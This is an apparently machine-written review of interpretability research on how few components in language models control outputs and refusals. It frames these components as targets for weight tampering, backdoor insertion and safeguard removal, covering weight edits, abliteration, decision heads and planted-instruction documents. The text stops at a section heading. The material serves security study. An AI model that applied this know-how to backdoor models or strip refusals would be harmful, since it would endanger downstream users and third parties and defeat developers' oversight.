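# Late-layer decision bottlenecks as targets for tampering and backdoor insertion in language models

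## What is a decision bottleneck, and who could tamper with one?

A decision bottleneck is a small set of components in a language model that controls a particular output choice across many inputs, such as which of two answers the model gives or whether it refuses a request. The idea comes from interpretability research, which studies what the internal parts of a neural network compute. It matters for security because anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters (weights) of an open-weight model. If a choice depends on only a few components, someone with the weights might be able to reverse it with a very small change that other people might not notice.

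### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the process as a running sum. Each token position has one vector, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector.

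Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a number, called its activation, from the current residual stream, then adds a fixed output vector scaled by that number to the stream. After the last layer, the readout turns the final residual stream into logits, one score for each possible next token, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Here, "component" means one attention head (or one of its output channels) or one MLP neuron.

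Since the layers only ever add to the stream, the score of a token *t* splits into one term per component. Leaving out bias terms:

$$\text{logit}(t) = x_0 \cdot r_t + \sum_c o_c \cdot r_t$$

Here $x_0$ is the vector the stream started from, $o_c$ is the vector that component *c* added, and $r_t$ is the direction in the stream that the readout scores as token *t*. Just before the readout, the model rescales the whole stream to a standard size by a factor that depends on all components together. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, folds the factor from the actual run into $r_t$, which makes the sum exact for that run.

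Suppose a model has to continue "The Colosseum is in the city of", and only three components matter. The numbers are invented.

| Component | Adds to "Rome" | Adds to "Paris" | Rome minus Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | +4 | +1 | +3 |
| Neuron B | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Neuron C | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Sum | 5 | 4 | +1 |

"Rome" wins by one logit, or 73 percent to 27 percent if these are the only two candidates. Without head A, "Paris" wins by three to one. Neuron B adds a good deal to "Rome" but just as much to "Paris", so it doesn't affect the choice. Neuron C reduces the lead of "Rome", which would be three logits without it. The last column, the logit difference, matters most because it cancels whatever raises both candidates equally. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust it above other measures for the same reason.

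### Removing and replacing components

The table predicts the effect of removing head A. Ablation measures the actual effect by removing a component's contribution and running the model again, and the result can differ a lot from the prediction. Oskin tested this on a 12-layer model with GPT-2 small's architecture, treating MLP neurons and attention channels as the contributors. Removing the top 4, 16 or 64 contributors lowered the predicted token's logit by only 42 to 50 percent of what the sum implied, because the remaining components computed something different once the others were gone. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which contribute little until a main head fails and then take over most of its function.

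The experimenter also has to replace the removed output with something. Zero is the simple choice, but it doesn't inherently mean "off" in a transformer, and *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for inspecting the models that score answers during training, treats zero ablation as pushing a model outside its normal states by construction. The experimenter can instead use the component's average output or its output on some other input. Oskin found that the choice hardly mattered for plain removal, as the three methods changed the same predictions to within seven percentage points.

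Activation patching takes the other-input option and makes a controlled experiment of it. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, set it out as three runs. The clean run uses the input of interest, and the experimenter stores every component's output. The corrupt run uses a damaged or altered input, so that the model answers differently. The patched run repeats the corrupt one, except that one component gets its stored clean output back. With LD for the logit difference:

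$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}} \times 100\%$$

In this example, the clean run uses the Colosseum prompt and has a difference of +1. The corrupt prompt names the Louvre instead, so "Paris" leads and the difference is −4. If restoring head A's clean output in the corrupt run brings the difference to 0, recovery is (0 + 4) / (1 + 4), or 80 percent. The experiment can also be reversed by putting a corrupt output into the clean run to see how the difference changes.

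### Four tests for a claimed bottleneck

These tools answer different questions, and a set of components can pass one test and fail the next.

The most familiar test is for necessity, in which the experimenter removes the set of components and checks whether the model's choice changes. The result is meaningful only when compared with the effect of removing the same number of components at random. If the choice doesn't change, that is weak evidence that the set plays no role, because other components may act as backups. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the problem with logic gates. If either of two components is enough to produce an answer (an OR gate), breaking one changes nothing, so both look unimportant. If the answer needs both (an AND gate), breaking either one shows that it matters, but restoring only one when both are broken does nothing.

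The set is sufficient if it can produce the choice by itself, which can be tested weakly or strictly. The weak test is high recovery in a patching experiment. In Heimersheim and Nanda's toy example, a circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head carries "Nobel" forward, and a later neuron combines it with "Peace". Restoring only the neuron brings back "Prize" because its stored output already includes the head's contribution, even though the head is just as necessary. This matters especially in late layers, where a component can score well simply because it comes after the ones that made the choice.

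Oskin's test is stricter. It keeps a set of components at one position, zeroes every other neuron and attention channel there, and lets the kept components recompute. A set that passes may not be the only one that would. When Oskin searched for such a set from two different starting points, about a fifth of the resulting pairs of sets had no component in common. If a model contains several sets that can each produce the same prediction, disabling one of them may not change that prediction.

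To test for control, the experimenter changes the set's output and checks whether the choice moves to a particular alternative; merely breaking the model does not count. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that patching a chosen direction inside a component can change the output through a normally inactive pathway, leading the experimenter to credit the direction with a role it never plays in ordinary use. This is a serious error for someone explaining the model, but it doesn't matter to an attacker, who only needs the direction to change the output.

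Breadth is whether the same set of components matters across many inputs. Patching a few prompts cannot settle this, because the results hold only for the kind of prompt tested. Patching also finds only what differs between the two runs. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a sentence about which country each leads reveals components that handle the person, but misses any that establish that the answer should be a country. Without breadth, a small set accounts for only one prediction, and an attacker would have to find a new set for the next prompt.

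By definition, a decision bottleneck must have both control and breadth. Deleting one eliminates a behaviour only if the bottleneck is also necessary for that behaviour.

### Why late components could attract an attacker

A change in an early layer passes through every later layer, which makes its effect hard to predict, while a change in the final layer passes through only the rescaling and the readout. Changes in late layers, meaning the last third of the stack, have few layers left to pass through. In Oskin's 12-layer model, a vector added before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction by the time it reached the readout, while one added in the last third kept up to eight tenths, though preservation dropped again in the top layer.

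Results from two other papers are consistent with this. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) deleted features tied to single words in several models. Deleting them in early layers disrupted the layers that followed, whereas deleting them in late layers changed the output directly. These features are directions that a separate network extracts from the stream, so the result applies to heads and neurons only by analogy. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that the second half of a model's layers has little influence on later computation, apart from some special layers at the top, and mostly refines the output probabilities.

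So a late edit should be predictable and cause few side effects elsewhere. But late layers can affect the output directly without being important to the decision. If they mainly refine a choice that earlier layers have made, editing them is a convenient way to overwrite the result, but studying them is unlikely to show where the model made the choice. A late component also acts on one next token at a time, while a decision such as refusing shapes a whole answer.

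### Who changes the weights

Tampering is any change to a model's weights or internal activations made to alter its behaviour against the wishes of its developer or user. One form is a weight edit, which changes chosen weights directly, without ordinary training. Another is a fine-tuning attack, which trains the model further to remove safeguards or add unwanted behaviour. Three kinds of people could tamper with a model, each with different aims.

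A republisher downloads an open-weight model, alters it and uploads the result for others to use. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the checkpoint (the saved file of weights) on a user's machine is frequently a compressed, retrained or merged version from a public hub such as Hugging Face, rather than the original release. A malicious republisher needs the model to seem normal, so they want a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. The victim is whoever downloads the file. If the model runs as an agent with access to files, passwords and a command line, the damage can extend to anything those permissions allow, though the model only emits requests, which the surrounding software may still reject (Tanveer, 2026, *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*). Tanveer also explains that the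 usual file check is little help, because a checksum only confirms that a file is the expected one, and a checksum supplied with a malicious file will match that file.

In 2023 the company Mithril Security edited the open model GPT-J-6B to state a chosen falsehood, uploaded it to Hugging Face and showed that it still performed normally on standard benchmarks. Zeng and colleagues cite this as a public proof of concept. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports criminal attacks. It describes a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on the site, which found five malicious ones with 2,428 downloads in total. In the main campaign, the malware was in the file containing the weights but not in the weights. Attackers therefore already republish models, but the scan doesn't show that they edit weights, and a malware scan would probably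 miss such edits.

An insider at a developer can alter a model before anyone outside sees it, which extends the problem to proprietary models. The insiders listed in *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) include recruits of foreign intelligence services, ideologues and employees with a grievance. The paper singles out executives, who can often override security controls, and engineers, who handle the weights with less scrutiny. Some insiders would want to sabotage the model so that it performs worse. Others would want to subvert it so that it serves the attacker, through either a backdoor or what Banerjee and Aarne call a secret loyalty, a standing disposition to advance someone's interests without any trigger. Either attack would harm everyone who relies on the developer's model.

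Banerjee and Aarne nonetheless consider direct changes to weights less of a threat than poisoned training data, because such changes leave traces such as rows of zeros or a jump in the model's error compared with logged checkpoints. This argument is convincing for their examples, deleting weights and adding random noise, but much less so for a small edit designed to leave ordinary predictions unchanged. The developer's earlier checkpoints do make an insider's edit easier to detect, because any of them can serve as a reference model, a trusted copy to compare with the suspect one.

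A user who removes the safeguards from their own copy of a model wants it to stop refusing requests. They don't need to deceive anyone, and the people at risk are third parties. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that many users will probably lack the skill or incentive to do this, and identifies highly motivated users as the concern. The skill barrier looks lower than that suggests. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original models with safeguards removed on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies. Monthly output of the originals rose from about 89 to about 338 after an automated tool appeared. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the site had more than 6,500 models labelled as having safeguards removed in July 2026.

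People build applications on these models for different reasons. 10a Labs found 1,643 such applications and classed 25 percent as explicitly malicious, built for purposes such as fraud or malware, and the rest as ambiguous. General chatbots were the largest group. Since a developer cannot recall a model once it has been downloaded, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include malicious fine-tuning.

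### Suppressing a decision and inserting a new one

The user who strips safeguards wants to suppress a decision the model already makes, while the republisher with a backdoor usually wants to insert a new one. In the Colosseum example, suppression means silencing head A so that "Rome" loses. Insertion means adding a fourth component that stays at zero on ordinary text and gives "Paris" +3 when a trigger appears. "Paris" then beats "Rome" by seven to five, without any change to A, B or C.

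Only suppression depends on how the model makes its own choices. It is easy if the decision depends on a few necessary components, and harder if other components can compensate. Insertion requires components that can influence the output, but they need not have played any part in the original decision. Zeng and colleagues provide the clearest case, since they reuse dormant neurons, which are defined as neurons whose removal barely changes the model's predictions on normal inputs, so they are not a bottleneck for anything the model normally does. A backdoor that occupies a few late neurons is therefore poor evidence that ordinary answers or refusals depend on a few late neurons, and a model whose refusals were spread across thousands of components could still be easy to backdoor.

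Some attacks combine tampering with backdoor insertion. Zeng and colleagues cite several weight edits that insert a trigger whose only effect is to suppress refusal. For these edits, it matters both how easily the trigger can be inserted and how concentrated the original refusal decision was.

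## How many components decide an ordinary next word or answer, and how late do they act?

Of the tens or hundreds of thousands of components in a language model, between a handful and a few hundred account for a typical next word. But the set changes from word to word, so most of these sets fail the test of breadth. Better candidates for a decision bottleneck come from tasks in which the model picks one option from a list. In those tasks, some of the most important components are nearer the middle of the model than the end.

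### Counting the components behind one word

The main model in Oskin's study has 46,080 components, each an MLP neuron or one output channel of an attention head. For 115 confident predictions on ordinary text, Oskin added up the components' contributions to the predicted token's logit, largest first, and counted how many it took to reach 90 percent of the total. The median was 53, while a more common way of counting gave 23,971 for the same predictions.

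The gap arises because some contributions are negative. Suppose four components add 3, 2.5, 2 and 1.5 to a token's logit, 1,000 others add 0.1 each, and 990 more subtract 0.1 each. The net contribution is 9 + 100 − 99, or 10. The four large components supply 90 percent of that, while the other 1,990 almost cancel out. Ignoring the signs gives a total of 208, and reaching 90 percent of that takes most of the small components too.

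| What counts as the total | Total | 90 percent of it | Components needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net sum, keeping the signs | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Positive contributions only | 109 | 98.1 | 895 |
| Absolute values | 208 | 187.2 | 1,786 |

Contributions in real models cancel on this scale. In Oskin's main model, the contributions against the predicted token were typically 20 times as large as the net contribution, and the median across eighteen models was seven times. The count of components also depends on the unit, and falls from 53 to 24 if whole attention heads are counted instead of their channels.

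The cancelling contributions don't seem to come from components that suppress particular alternatives, so the signed count seems the better description of what supports a word. Oskin tested for such suppression using pairs of passages that share their last four tokens but lead to different confident predictions. In six models, the losing token kept 48 to 73 percent of the support it had in the passage where it won, and the winner led by a median of only three to five logits. Removing the eight components that most supported the winner changed the prediction in 30 to 72 percent of pairs. Removing the eight that pushed hardest against the loser made it win in only 8 to 26 percent, and would have helped any other token about as much.

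### Which count matters to an attacker

An attacker needs to change the predicted token, not explain 90 percent of a logit. Oskin measured something closer to this by removing the largest contributors one after another until the prediction changed. The strict sufficiency test described earlier counts the fewest components found that can produce the token alone. The table gives medians for the main model and the range of medians across twelve models from other developers, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. All counts combine MLP neurons and attention channels.

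| What Oskin counted | Main model | Twelve other models |
|---|---|---|
| Components carrying 90 percent, ignoring signs | 23,971 | 3,291 to 210,394 |
| Components carrying 90 percent, keeping signs | 53 | 31 to 330 |
| Top contributors to remove before the token changes | 13 | 6 to 34 |
| Components that can produce the token alone | 8 | 2 to 16 |

The removal count is the relevant one for someone who wants to suppress an answer. Removing the same number of random components almost never changed the prediction. Choosing components by signed contribution also affects other tokens less, relative to the target. When Oskin removed the top 16 components by signed contribution, the target token's logit fell by 5.1 times the average change in the rest of the vocabulary, compared with 2.9 times for the top 16 by absolute value. However, the median removal counts leave out predictions that did not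 change at any number of removals Oskin tried, which were up to 14 percent of predictions in some models.

The smallest number in the table, a median of two components in Qwen2.5 7B, is easy to overstate because it covers only the 32 of 60 predictions on which Oskin's search succeeded. In Llama-3.2 1B, the search succeeded on 60 of 150. The medians therefore leave out the harder predictions. The sets that the search did find are unusual, however. Eight random components never reproduced the main model's prediction, and the eight largest contributors did so only 7 percent of the time.

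The test also blanks out only one position in the text, so attention channels in the surviving set can still use what the whole model computed at earlier positions. An attacker who kept only two components of Mistral 7B would therefore not have a working model. When Oskin traced each prediction back through everything that fed it, the trace included 1 to 3 percent of the model, or 984 components in GPT-2 and 11,114 in Mistral.

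For an attacker inserting a new behaviour, the number to beat is the winner's lead, which was a few logits in the paired passages.

### Whether the same components serve many predictions

For ordinary text, different predictions mostly use different components. In the eleven outside models where Oskin checked this, 71 to 82 percent of the components in the 90-percent sets appeared in only one of the predictions tested, as did 79 to 100 percent of those in the smallest sufficient sets.

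Many components have more than one use. Over 1.5 million predictions, 54 percent of the main model's components ranked among the top 20 contributors at least 20 times. Components tend to promote grammatical families, such as first names or units of measurement, and only about one in a thousand promotes a single token. Silencing one would slightly weaken a whole family of words but rarely change which of two members the model prefers, so ordinary text is a poor target for a small, precise deletion.

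The answer can be very different for a narrower task. *Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) studied Qwen3-14B as it assigned diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries, with all 5,651 possible codes in the prompt. The model reasons in text and then writes each code one token at a time, starting with a letter that indicates a broad clinical area. Saha Roy ranked the model's 1,600 attention heads by their effect on that letter and tested the same top eight on every summary.

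Replacing those eight heads' outputs with their averages removed 62 percent of the model's preference for the letter it had written. Copying their outputs into a run on another patient's summary restored 67 percent of the original preference, even though the second summary favoured a different letter. Using eight random heads instead had almost no effect in either experiment. Removing the top 40 heads reversed the preference. Within this task, a small set of heads has both control and breadth.

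It is less clear how well that set of heads carries over to other prompts. When Saha Roy gave the model a shortlist instead of the full list of codes, the top eight heads recovered 47 percent of the preference, down from 67 percent, and the head that had ranked first dropped out of the group. A second model, QwQ-32B, relied on different heads. An attacker would probably have to repeat the search for each model, and perhaps for each way of posing the task.

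### Heads that copy the chosen option

The strongest evidence for a bottleneck in ordinary answers comes from multiple-choice questions. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) asked why a model that can answer a question correctly switches to a wrong answer after reading a persuasive argument for it. They tested Llama-3 8B, Gemma-3 12B, OLMo-2 7B and Qwen-3 4B.

Each question came in two versions with the same four options in the same order. One version opened with a neutral sentence and the other with an argument for one wrong option. Sun and colleagues kept only the cases where the argument worked and the model clearly preferred its chosen option both times. For Llama-3, this left 277 pairs of prompts built from 64 questions. They used activation patching to replace one head's output in the persuasive run with its output from the neutral run, and recorded how much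 the probability of the correct answer rose.

In Llama-3, restoring head 24 of layer 17 raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 47 percentage points, compared with 12 for the next best head. A single head also led by a wide margin in Gemma-3 (66 points) and OLMo-2 (36). Qwen-3 had two important heads in the same layer, which together restored 80 points. Sun and colleagues call these decision heads.

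They repeated the experiment on a task where the model chooses the best of four web documents, one of which contains a planted instruction to favour it. Llama-3's head 24 again came first, with 32 points. In Gemma-3, a head from the preceding layer scored slightly higher than the earlier leader. The overlap is good evidence that these heads matter across two kinds of multiple-choice question, but it doesn't show that they matter for everything a model does.

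Sun and colleagues found that three dimensions capture 85 percent of the variation in the output of head 24, a decision head in Llama-3. In those dimensions, the outputs form four clusters, one for each option, at the corners of a triangular pyramid. When persuasion succeeded, the output jumped from the correct option's corner to the wrong option's corner. Restoring only this three-dimensional part of the output worked at least as well as restoring all of it, while restoring only the rest did almost nothing.

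A further experiment suggests that the head mostly copies one option rather than comparing them. An attention head's output depends on which tokens it attends to and what content it carries over from them. Sun and colleagues restored only the head's attention pattern, leaving the carried content unchanged, and recovered 42 of the 47 points. The tokens of each option already contained a label identifying the option, and the head passed that label on nearly intact. The head's attention to an option depended mainly on a single direction in the option tokens' vectors. Heads in earlier layers had altered the vectors along that direction after attending to keywords in the persuasive passage. Much of the choosing therefore happens before the decision head.

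Copying is still enough to give an attacker control. As a defence, Sun and colleagues trained a small correction to the one or two decision heads in each model. It raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 points and preserved about 95 to 96 percent of the answers that had been correct without persuasion. Side effects were larger on the web documents, where the corrected models kept only 68 to 82 percent of their original choices when no document contained a planted instruction. Applying the same correction in reverse lowered accuracy on the factual questions by 31 to 42 points, while corrections trained on random heads in the same layers had negligible effects. Changing one or two heads can therefore make a model much worse at a whole class of questions, although the experiment wasn't designed as an attack and the paper's side-effect figures are for the defensive version.

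Sun and colleagues describe the decision heads as mid-layer. These papers count layers from zero, so Llama-3's layer 17 is the eighteenth of 32. The leading heads in Gemma-3 and OLMo-2 also come before the last third of the layers, while Qwen-3's two heads are in layer 24 of 36, the first layer of the last third. Late heads had smaller effects. In Llama-3, one head in each of the last two layers restored 11 or 12 points, perhaps because these heads strengthen a choice the model has already made.

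### Where a choice forms and where the model writes it out

Oskin's method favours late components because it credits each component only for what it adds directly to the output. By this measure, the last quarter of the layers holds 28 to 76 percent of the components in the smallest sufficient sets, compared with 25 percent if they were spread evenly. In the main model, the later half of the layers received about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half. But removing the later half's top 16 components changed 32 percent of predictions, and removing the earlier half's top 16 changed 29 percent.

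In one of the examples Oskin traced, the model predicts "have" because an attention channel in layer 1 drives a neuron in layer 10, which drives a neuron in layer 11, the final layer. The final-layer neuron promotes "have" more than any other word in the vocabulary, but the layer 1 channel is the only component whose removal changes the prediction.

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) analyzed the MLP in the final layer of GPT-2 Small and could name roles for 27 of its 3,072 neurons. Seven respond to different signs that the text is predictable. The other twenty act on the 11 percent of tokens where the model's prediction is very uncertain. Some push the output towards common words such as "the" and "in", some suppress wrong candidates, and a few detect boundaries between clauses or paragraphs.

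Removing all twenty of these final-layer neurons, despite their clear roles, raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 2.1 percent. The neuron that best indicates whether the group is active reflects the process but does not control it, and removing it changed perplexity by less than 0.1 percent. A component that is easy to interpret is therefore not necessarily a bottleneck. Balogh studied a single small model, and the prediction that larger models have a similar structure in their final layers is untested.

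The same paper gives a better idea of when predictions form. Balogh translated the residual stream after each layer into a guess at the next token and recorded when the correct token first came top. This happened at each of layers 7, 8 and 9 for about 6 percent of tokens, and at the final layer for 3 percent. Oskin's main model, which has the same architecture, first carries its eventual prediction at layer 8, the start of the last third of its 12 layers. So predictions usually become readable late, but before the final layer.

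Two studies of residual stream geometry find a similar change in larger models. *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 144 questions, such as which month comes four months after May. Altering the vectors of the input words, to make "May" resemble another month, changed the answer in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, while altering the vector at the last position, where the answer will appear, changed it in roughly the last third.

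They then separated each vector's direction from its length. In the last third of the layers, altering only the direction at the last position still changed the answer, while altering only the length had no effect at any depth. This fits how the readout works, since the final stream's direction determines which token scores highest and its length mostly affects how much probability that token gets.

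The results also fit well with those of Sun and colleagues. If heads between the middle and two-thirds of the way through the model copy the chosen option to the last position, changes after those layers should have a large effect at the last position and little effect at the input words. No one has tested both parts of this account on the same model and task, so the match could be partly a coincidence.

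Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, used a less direct method on far more models, 28 in all. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of the vectors at each layer, meaning the smallest number of coordinates that could describe them. On multiple-choice questions, this dimension typically peaked in the middle layers and then fell. The layers' ability to predict the right answer often improved sharply around or just after the peak. The estimates ranged from about 5 to 37, in models whose vectors have 768 to 4,096 coordinates.

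Joshi and colleagues call this relationship correlational. Even if it were causal, a low dimension would not imply few components, because thousands of neurons can write along the same few directions. The study supports the idea that a model's answer becomes fixed after the middle layers, but it does not identify which components an attacker would need to edit.

Saha Roy's medical coding experiments separate the two stages most directly. For 36 percent of first letters, the model could give the right letter when forced to answer early, a median of seven tokens before it would have written it. The heads behind this early answer were mostly in layers 12 to 23 of 40. The heads that acted when the model wrote the letter were concentrated in layers 24 to 31, although the highest-ranked one was in the final layer. The top eight heads at each stage did not overlap.

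Disabling 16 of the earlier heads damaged the forced early answer much more than the letter the model eventually wrote, so an answer that can be extracted early is not yet fixed. When Saha Roy swapped in the residual stream from another patient's run, one layer at a time, the choice of letter was present at the writing position only from layer 24 onwards. An attacker who wants to control what the model writes would do better to target the later heads, even though earlier ones did much of the reading of the summary.

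### How much of a late change reaches the output

Late changes keep more of their direction than early ones, though how much they keep depends partly on the type of vector. On a scale where 1 means an unchanged direction, early changes scored about 0.1, while the four types of vector that Oskin added before the final layer scored between 0.33 and 0.81. Late changes also spread less to other positions in the text. The effect on those positions, relative to the effect at the altered ones, fell from 0.40 at the bottom of the model to 0.04 at the top.

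The drop at the top layer affects only vectors that point directly at a particular token. These scored 0.12 lower when Oskin added them before the final layer than when Oskin added them one layer earlier, while the other three types improved. Oskin suggests that the final layer reacts to content that already resembles an output and uses it up.

Random directions survived best at every depth, but they have no particular effect on the output unless a later component responds to them. Of the four types, only the vectors that pointed at a token changed the output predictably. An attacker might therefore get cleaner results just below the final layer than in it, but the measurement comes from a small model and concerns the vector's direction, not whether an attack succeeds.

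Oskin also edited weights, without training, to add associations the model didn't have. Changing one little-used MLP neuron moved a chosen word from rank 578 to first place wherever a chosen cue word appeared. Elsewhere, the word's rank barely moved, from 778 to 782, and the model's loss on other text rose by 0.25%. To get a word into the top ten, this method raised loss about one-fortieth as much as a standard editing method that changes a whole layer's MLP weights.

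Those results are for edits that worked. To meet Oskin's stricter standard, an edit had to move the word into the top ten after the cue without raising it elsewhere, and increase the loss by less than 10 percent. Between a quarter and a third of basic single-neuron edits passed, and a refinement raised this to 75 percent. Only 10 percent of edits to a single attention channel passed. A more elaborate edit, which also required a second word earlier in the text, met a similar standard in 28 of 90 attempts. Oskin scored the edits for success and side effects, but not for how easily a defender could find them.

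At moderate strength, the single-neuron edits took effect in nearly every trial at every depth up to layer 8 of the 12-layer model, so they didn't have to be made in the last layers. Late layers may be convenient for an attacker, but these results don't show that an attack requires them.

### Backups, alternative circuits and narrow tasks

Backup components complicate all the removal results, because they can compensate for a component that has been removed. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect in 2023. In Oskin's later tests, compensation protected the model only partly, and removing the top 128 components changed nearly every prediction.

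In Oskin's comparison of the two halves of the model, removing top components from the later half changed barely more predictions than removing them from the earlier half. This gives little support to the idea that late removals do more damage because fewer layers remain to compensate. The comparison doesn't settle the question, since removing an early component also affects everything that depends on it.

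Compensation can also hide important components. In Qwen-3, Sun and colleagues restored 28 points with one decision head and 36 with the other, but 80 with both. Part of the difference may arise because probabilities don't simply add, but a search that tests one head at a time would still understate the pair's combined effect.

The choice of measurement can also mislead. Removing components shrinks the residual stream, and the rescaling before the readout then enlarges every logit. Oskin found that in GPT-2, at the typical number of removals, the change in a token's logit and the change in its lead over the strongest competing token had opposite signs in 39 percent of cases. The lead is the better measure, for the same reason that the logit difference is.

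Balogh found a similar problem with a popular method for locating neurons that supposedly store facts. For each of 20 factual prompts, the method selected 20 neurons in GPT-2 Small's final MLP. Removing them raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average. An attacker who tried to erase a fact by removing these neurons would usually have strengthened it.

Another objection is that a model may have several circuits for the same behaviour, as Oskin's searches from two starting points suggested. Searches starting from random components succeeded on 85 percent of predictions, compared with 89 percent for those starting from the top contributors, and both found sets of the same median size. Some pairs of sets had no components in common, but about half the pairs shared at least half their components.

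The clearest bottlenecks also come from unusually structured tasks. A multiple-choice prompt lists the possible answers, so a head can select one by attending to it, but an ordinary sentence has no such list. Sun and colleagues leave open whether the same heads matter when a model writes freely. Joshi and colleagues saw a more gradual transition when models answered arithmetic questions without answer options.

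Saha Roy also tested Qwen3-14B on labelling legal documents and writing code. The highest-ranked heads restored more of the model's choices than random heads did, by 43 percentage points for the legal documents and 35 for the code. This suggests concentrated control isn't limited to questions with four options. But these tests, too, looked at single tokens at points where the output has a fixed structure. A free-form answer has hundreds of tokens, and other components could change its course at any of them.

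## Does refusing a harmful request depend on a few components?

A few components can control refusal, but there is much less evidence that refusal depends on them. Researchers have stopped many open-weight models from refusing by changing one direction in the residual stream, and in seven models they did it by overriding a single MLP neuron. But removing one attention head almost never changes a refusal, and studies that remove dozens of heads have produced conflicting results. Most components that researchers have linked to refusing harmful requests are nearer the middle of the model than the end.

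### One direction or several?

The idea that refusal has a simple internal control goes back to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). In each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, they found a direction in the residual stream that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Erasing that direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. The finding led to "abliteration", a common way of removing refusals from open-weight models.

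One direction doesn't mean one component, however, so the result demonstrates control and breadth without showing how many components are involved.

Later papers dispute that a single direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026), which tests model safety across languages, summarises two of the main challenges. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each mediate refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for recognising harm from a direction for refusing. A jailbreak (a prompt written to get around safeguards) can therefore stop a model from refusing even though the model still represents the request as harmful. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) found that removing several related directions suppresses refusal more often than removing one.

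In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some kinds concern safety, such as hate speech or help with crime. In others, the model declines because a request is incomplete or asks for something the model cannot do. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of directions typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

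Adding any of the eleven directions nevertheless had much the same effect. At the strength Joad and colleagues report for Gemma, the model refused at least 92 percent of harmful prompts and at least 93 percent of harmless ones, whichever direction was added. The choice of direction mostly changed how the model refused, such as whether it cited the law or pointed out that it has no body.

Removing directions gave less uniform results. Removing a direction taken from one kind of refusal made models answer between 0 and 74 percent of the harmful prompts they had refused, depending on the direction and the model. Removing a direction computed from all eleven kinds together made them answer 70 to 87 percent. So any one of these directions is enough to make a model refuse, but removing one often leaves enough of the others for the model to keep refusing. Joad and colleagues explain this by proposing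 that all kinds of refusal share a core of features, with a long tail of other features for particular topics and styles.

Joad and colleagues took their directions from layers 12 to 16 in the two 32-layer models and from layer 20 of 42 in Gemma. Interventions on refusal worked best at those layers, which are well before the last third of each model.

### Which parts of the model write the direction?

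Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, traced the refusal direction back to the parts of the model that produce it. They studied whole attention or MLP blocks, which are much larger than the single heads and neurons counted elsewhere. In four models with 2 to 24 billion parameters, they looked for the smallest group of blocks for which removing the direction from those blocks' outputs alone would suppress refusal.

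The groups had 10 to 13 blocks each, or 28 to 48 percent of the blocks before the layer where the intervention worked best. Intervening on these groups reproduced 88 to 101 percent of the full effect. Intervening on the remaining blocks instead gave an attack success rate of only 2 to 3 percent in Gemma 2 2B and Phi-4 Mini, but 18 percent in Mistral Small 3.2 and 35 percent in Qwen3-4B. Mistral and Qwen seem to have more redundancy.

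A third of the blocks is far more than a few components, although Siu and colleagues call these mechanisms sparse. Attention blocks accounted for most of the difference between harmful and harmless requests, while some MLP blocks worked against refusal. All the selected blocks were between layers 4 and 18, but the search excluded everything after the intervention layer.

Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, found that individual attention heads act in sequence. In Qwen3-8B, a "gate" head in layer 17 responds to sensitive content, and heads in later layers, including layers 22 and 23, strengthen the signal towards refusal. Removing the gate reduced the direct contribution of five of the six later heads that Frank tested. Phi-4-mini and Gemma 2 2B showed the same order with different heads.

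Ranking attention heads by their direct contribution to the output can easily miss the gate, which came 292nd of the 1,152 heads in Qwen3-8B. The top head in an earlier ranking was in the final layer. Oskin's counts for ordinary words had the same bias towards late components.

The gate isn't necessary for refusal either. When Frank removed it from Phi-4-mini, the model still refused all 30 test prompts. Intervening on 26 heads across several layers cut the number of refusals to 18, while a similar intervention in Gemma cut it only from 30 to 29. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that removing any one of the 336 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B did not reduce refusal.

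### A single neuron that controls refusal

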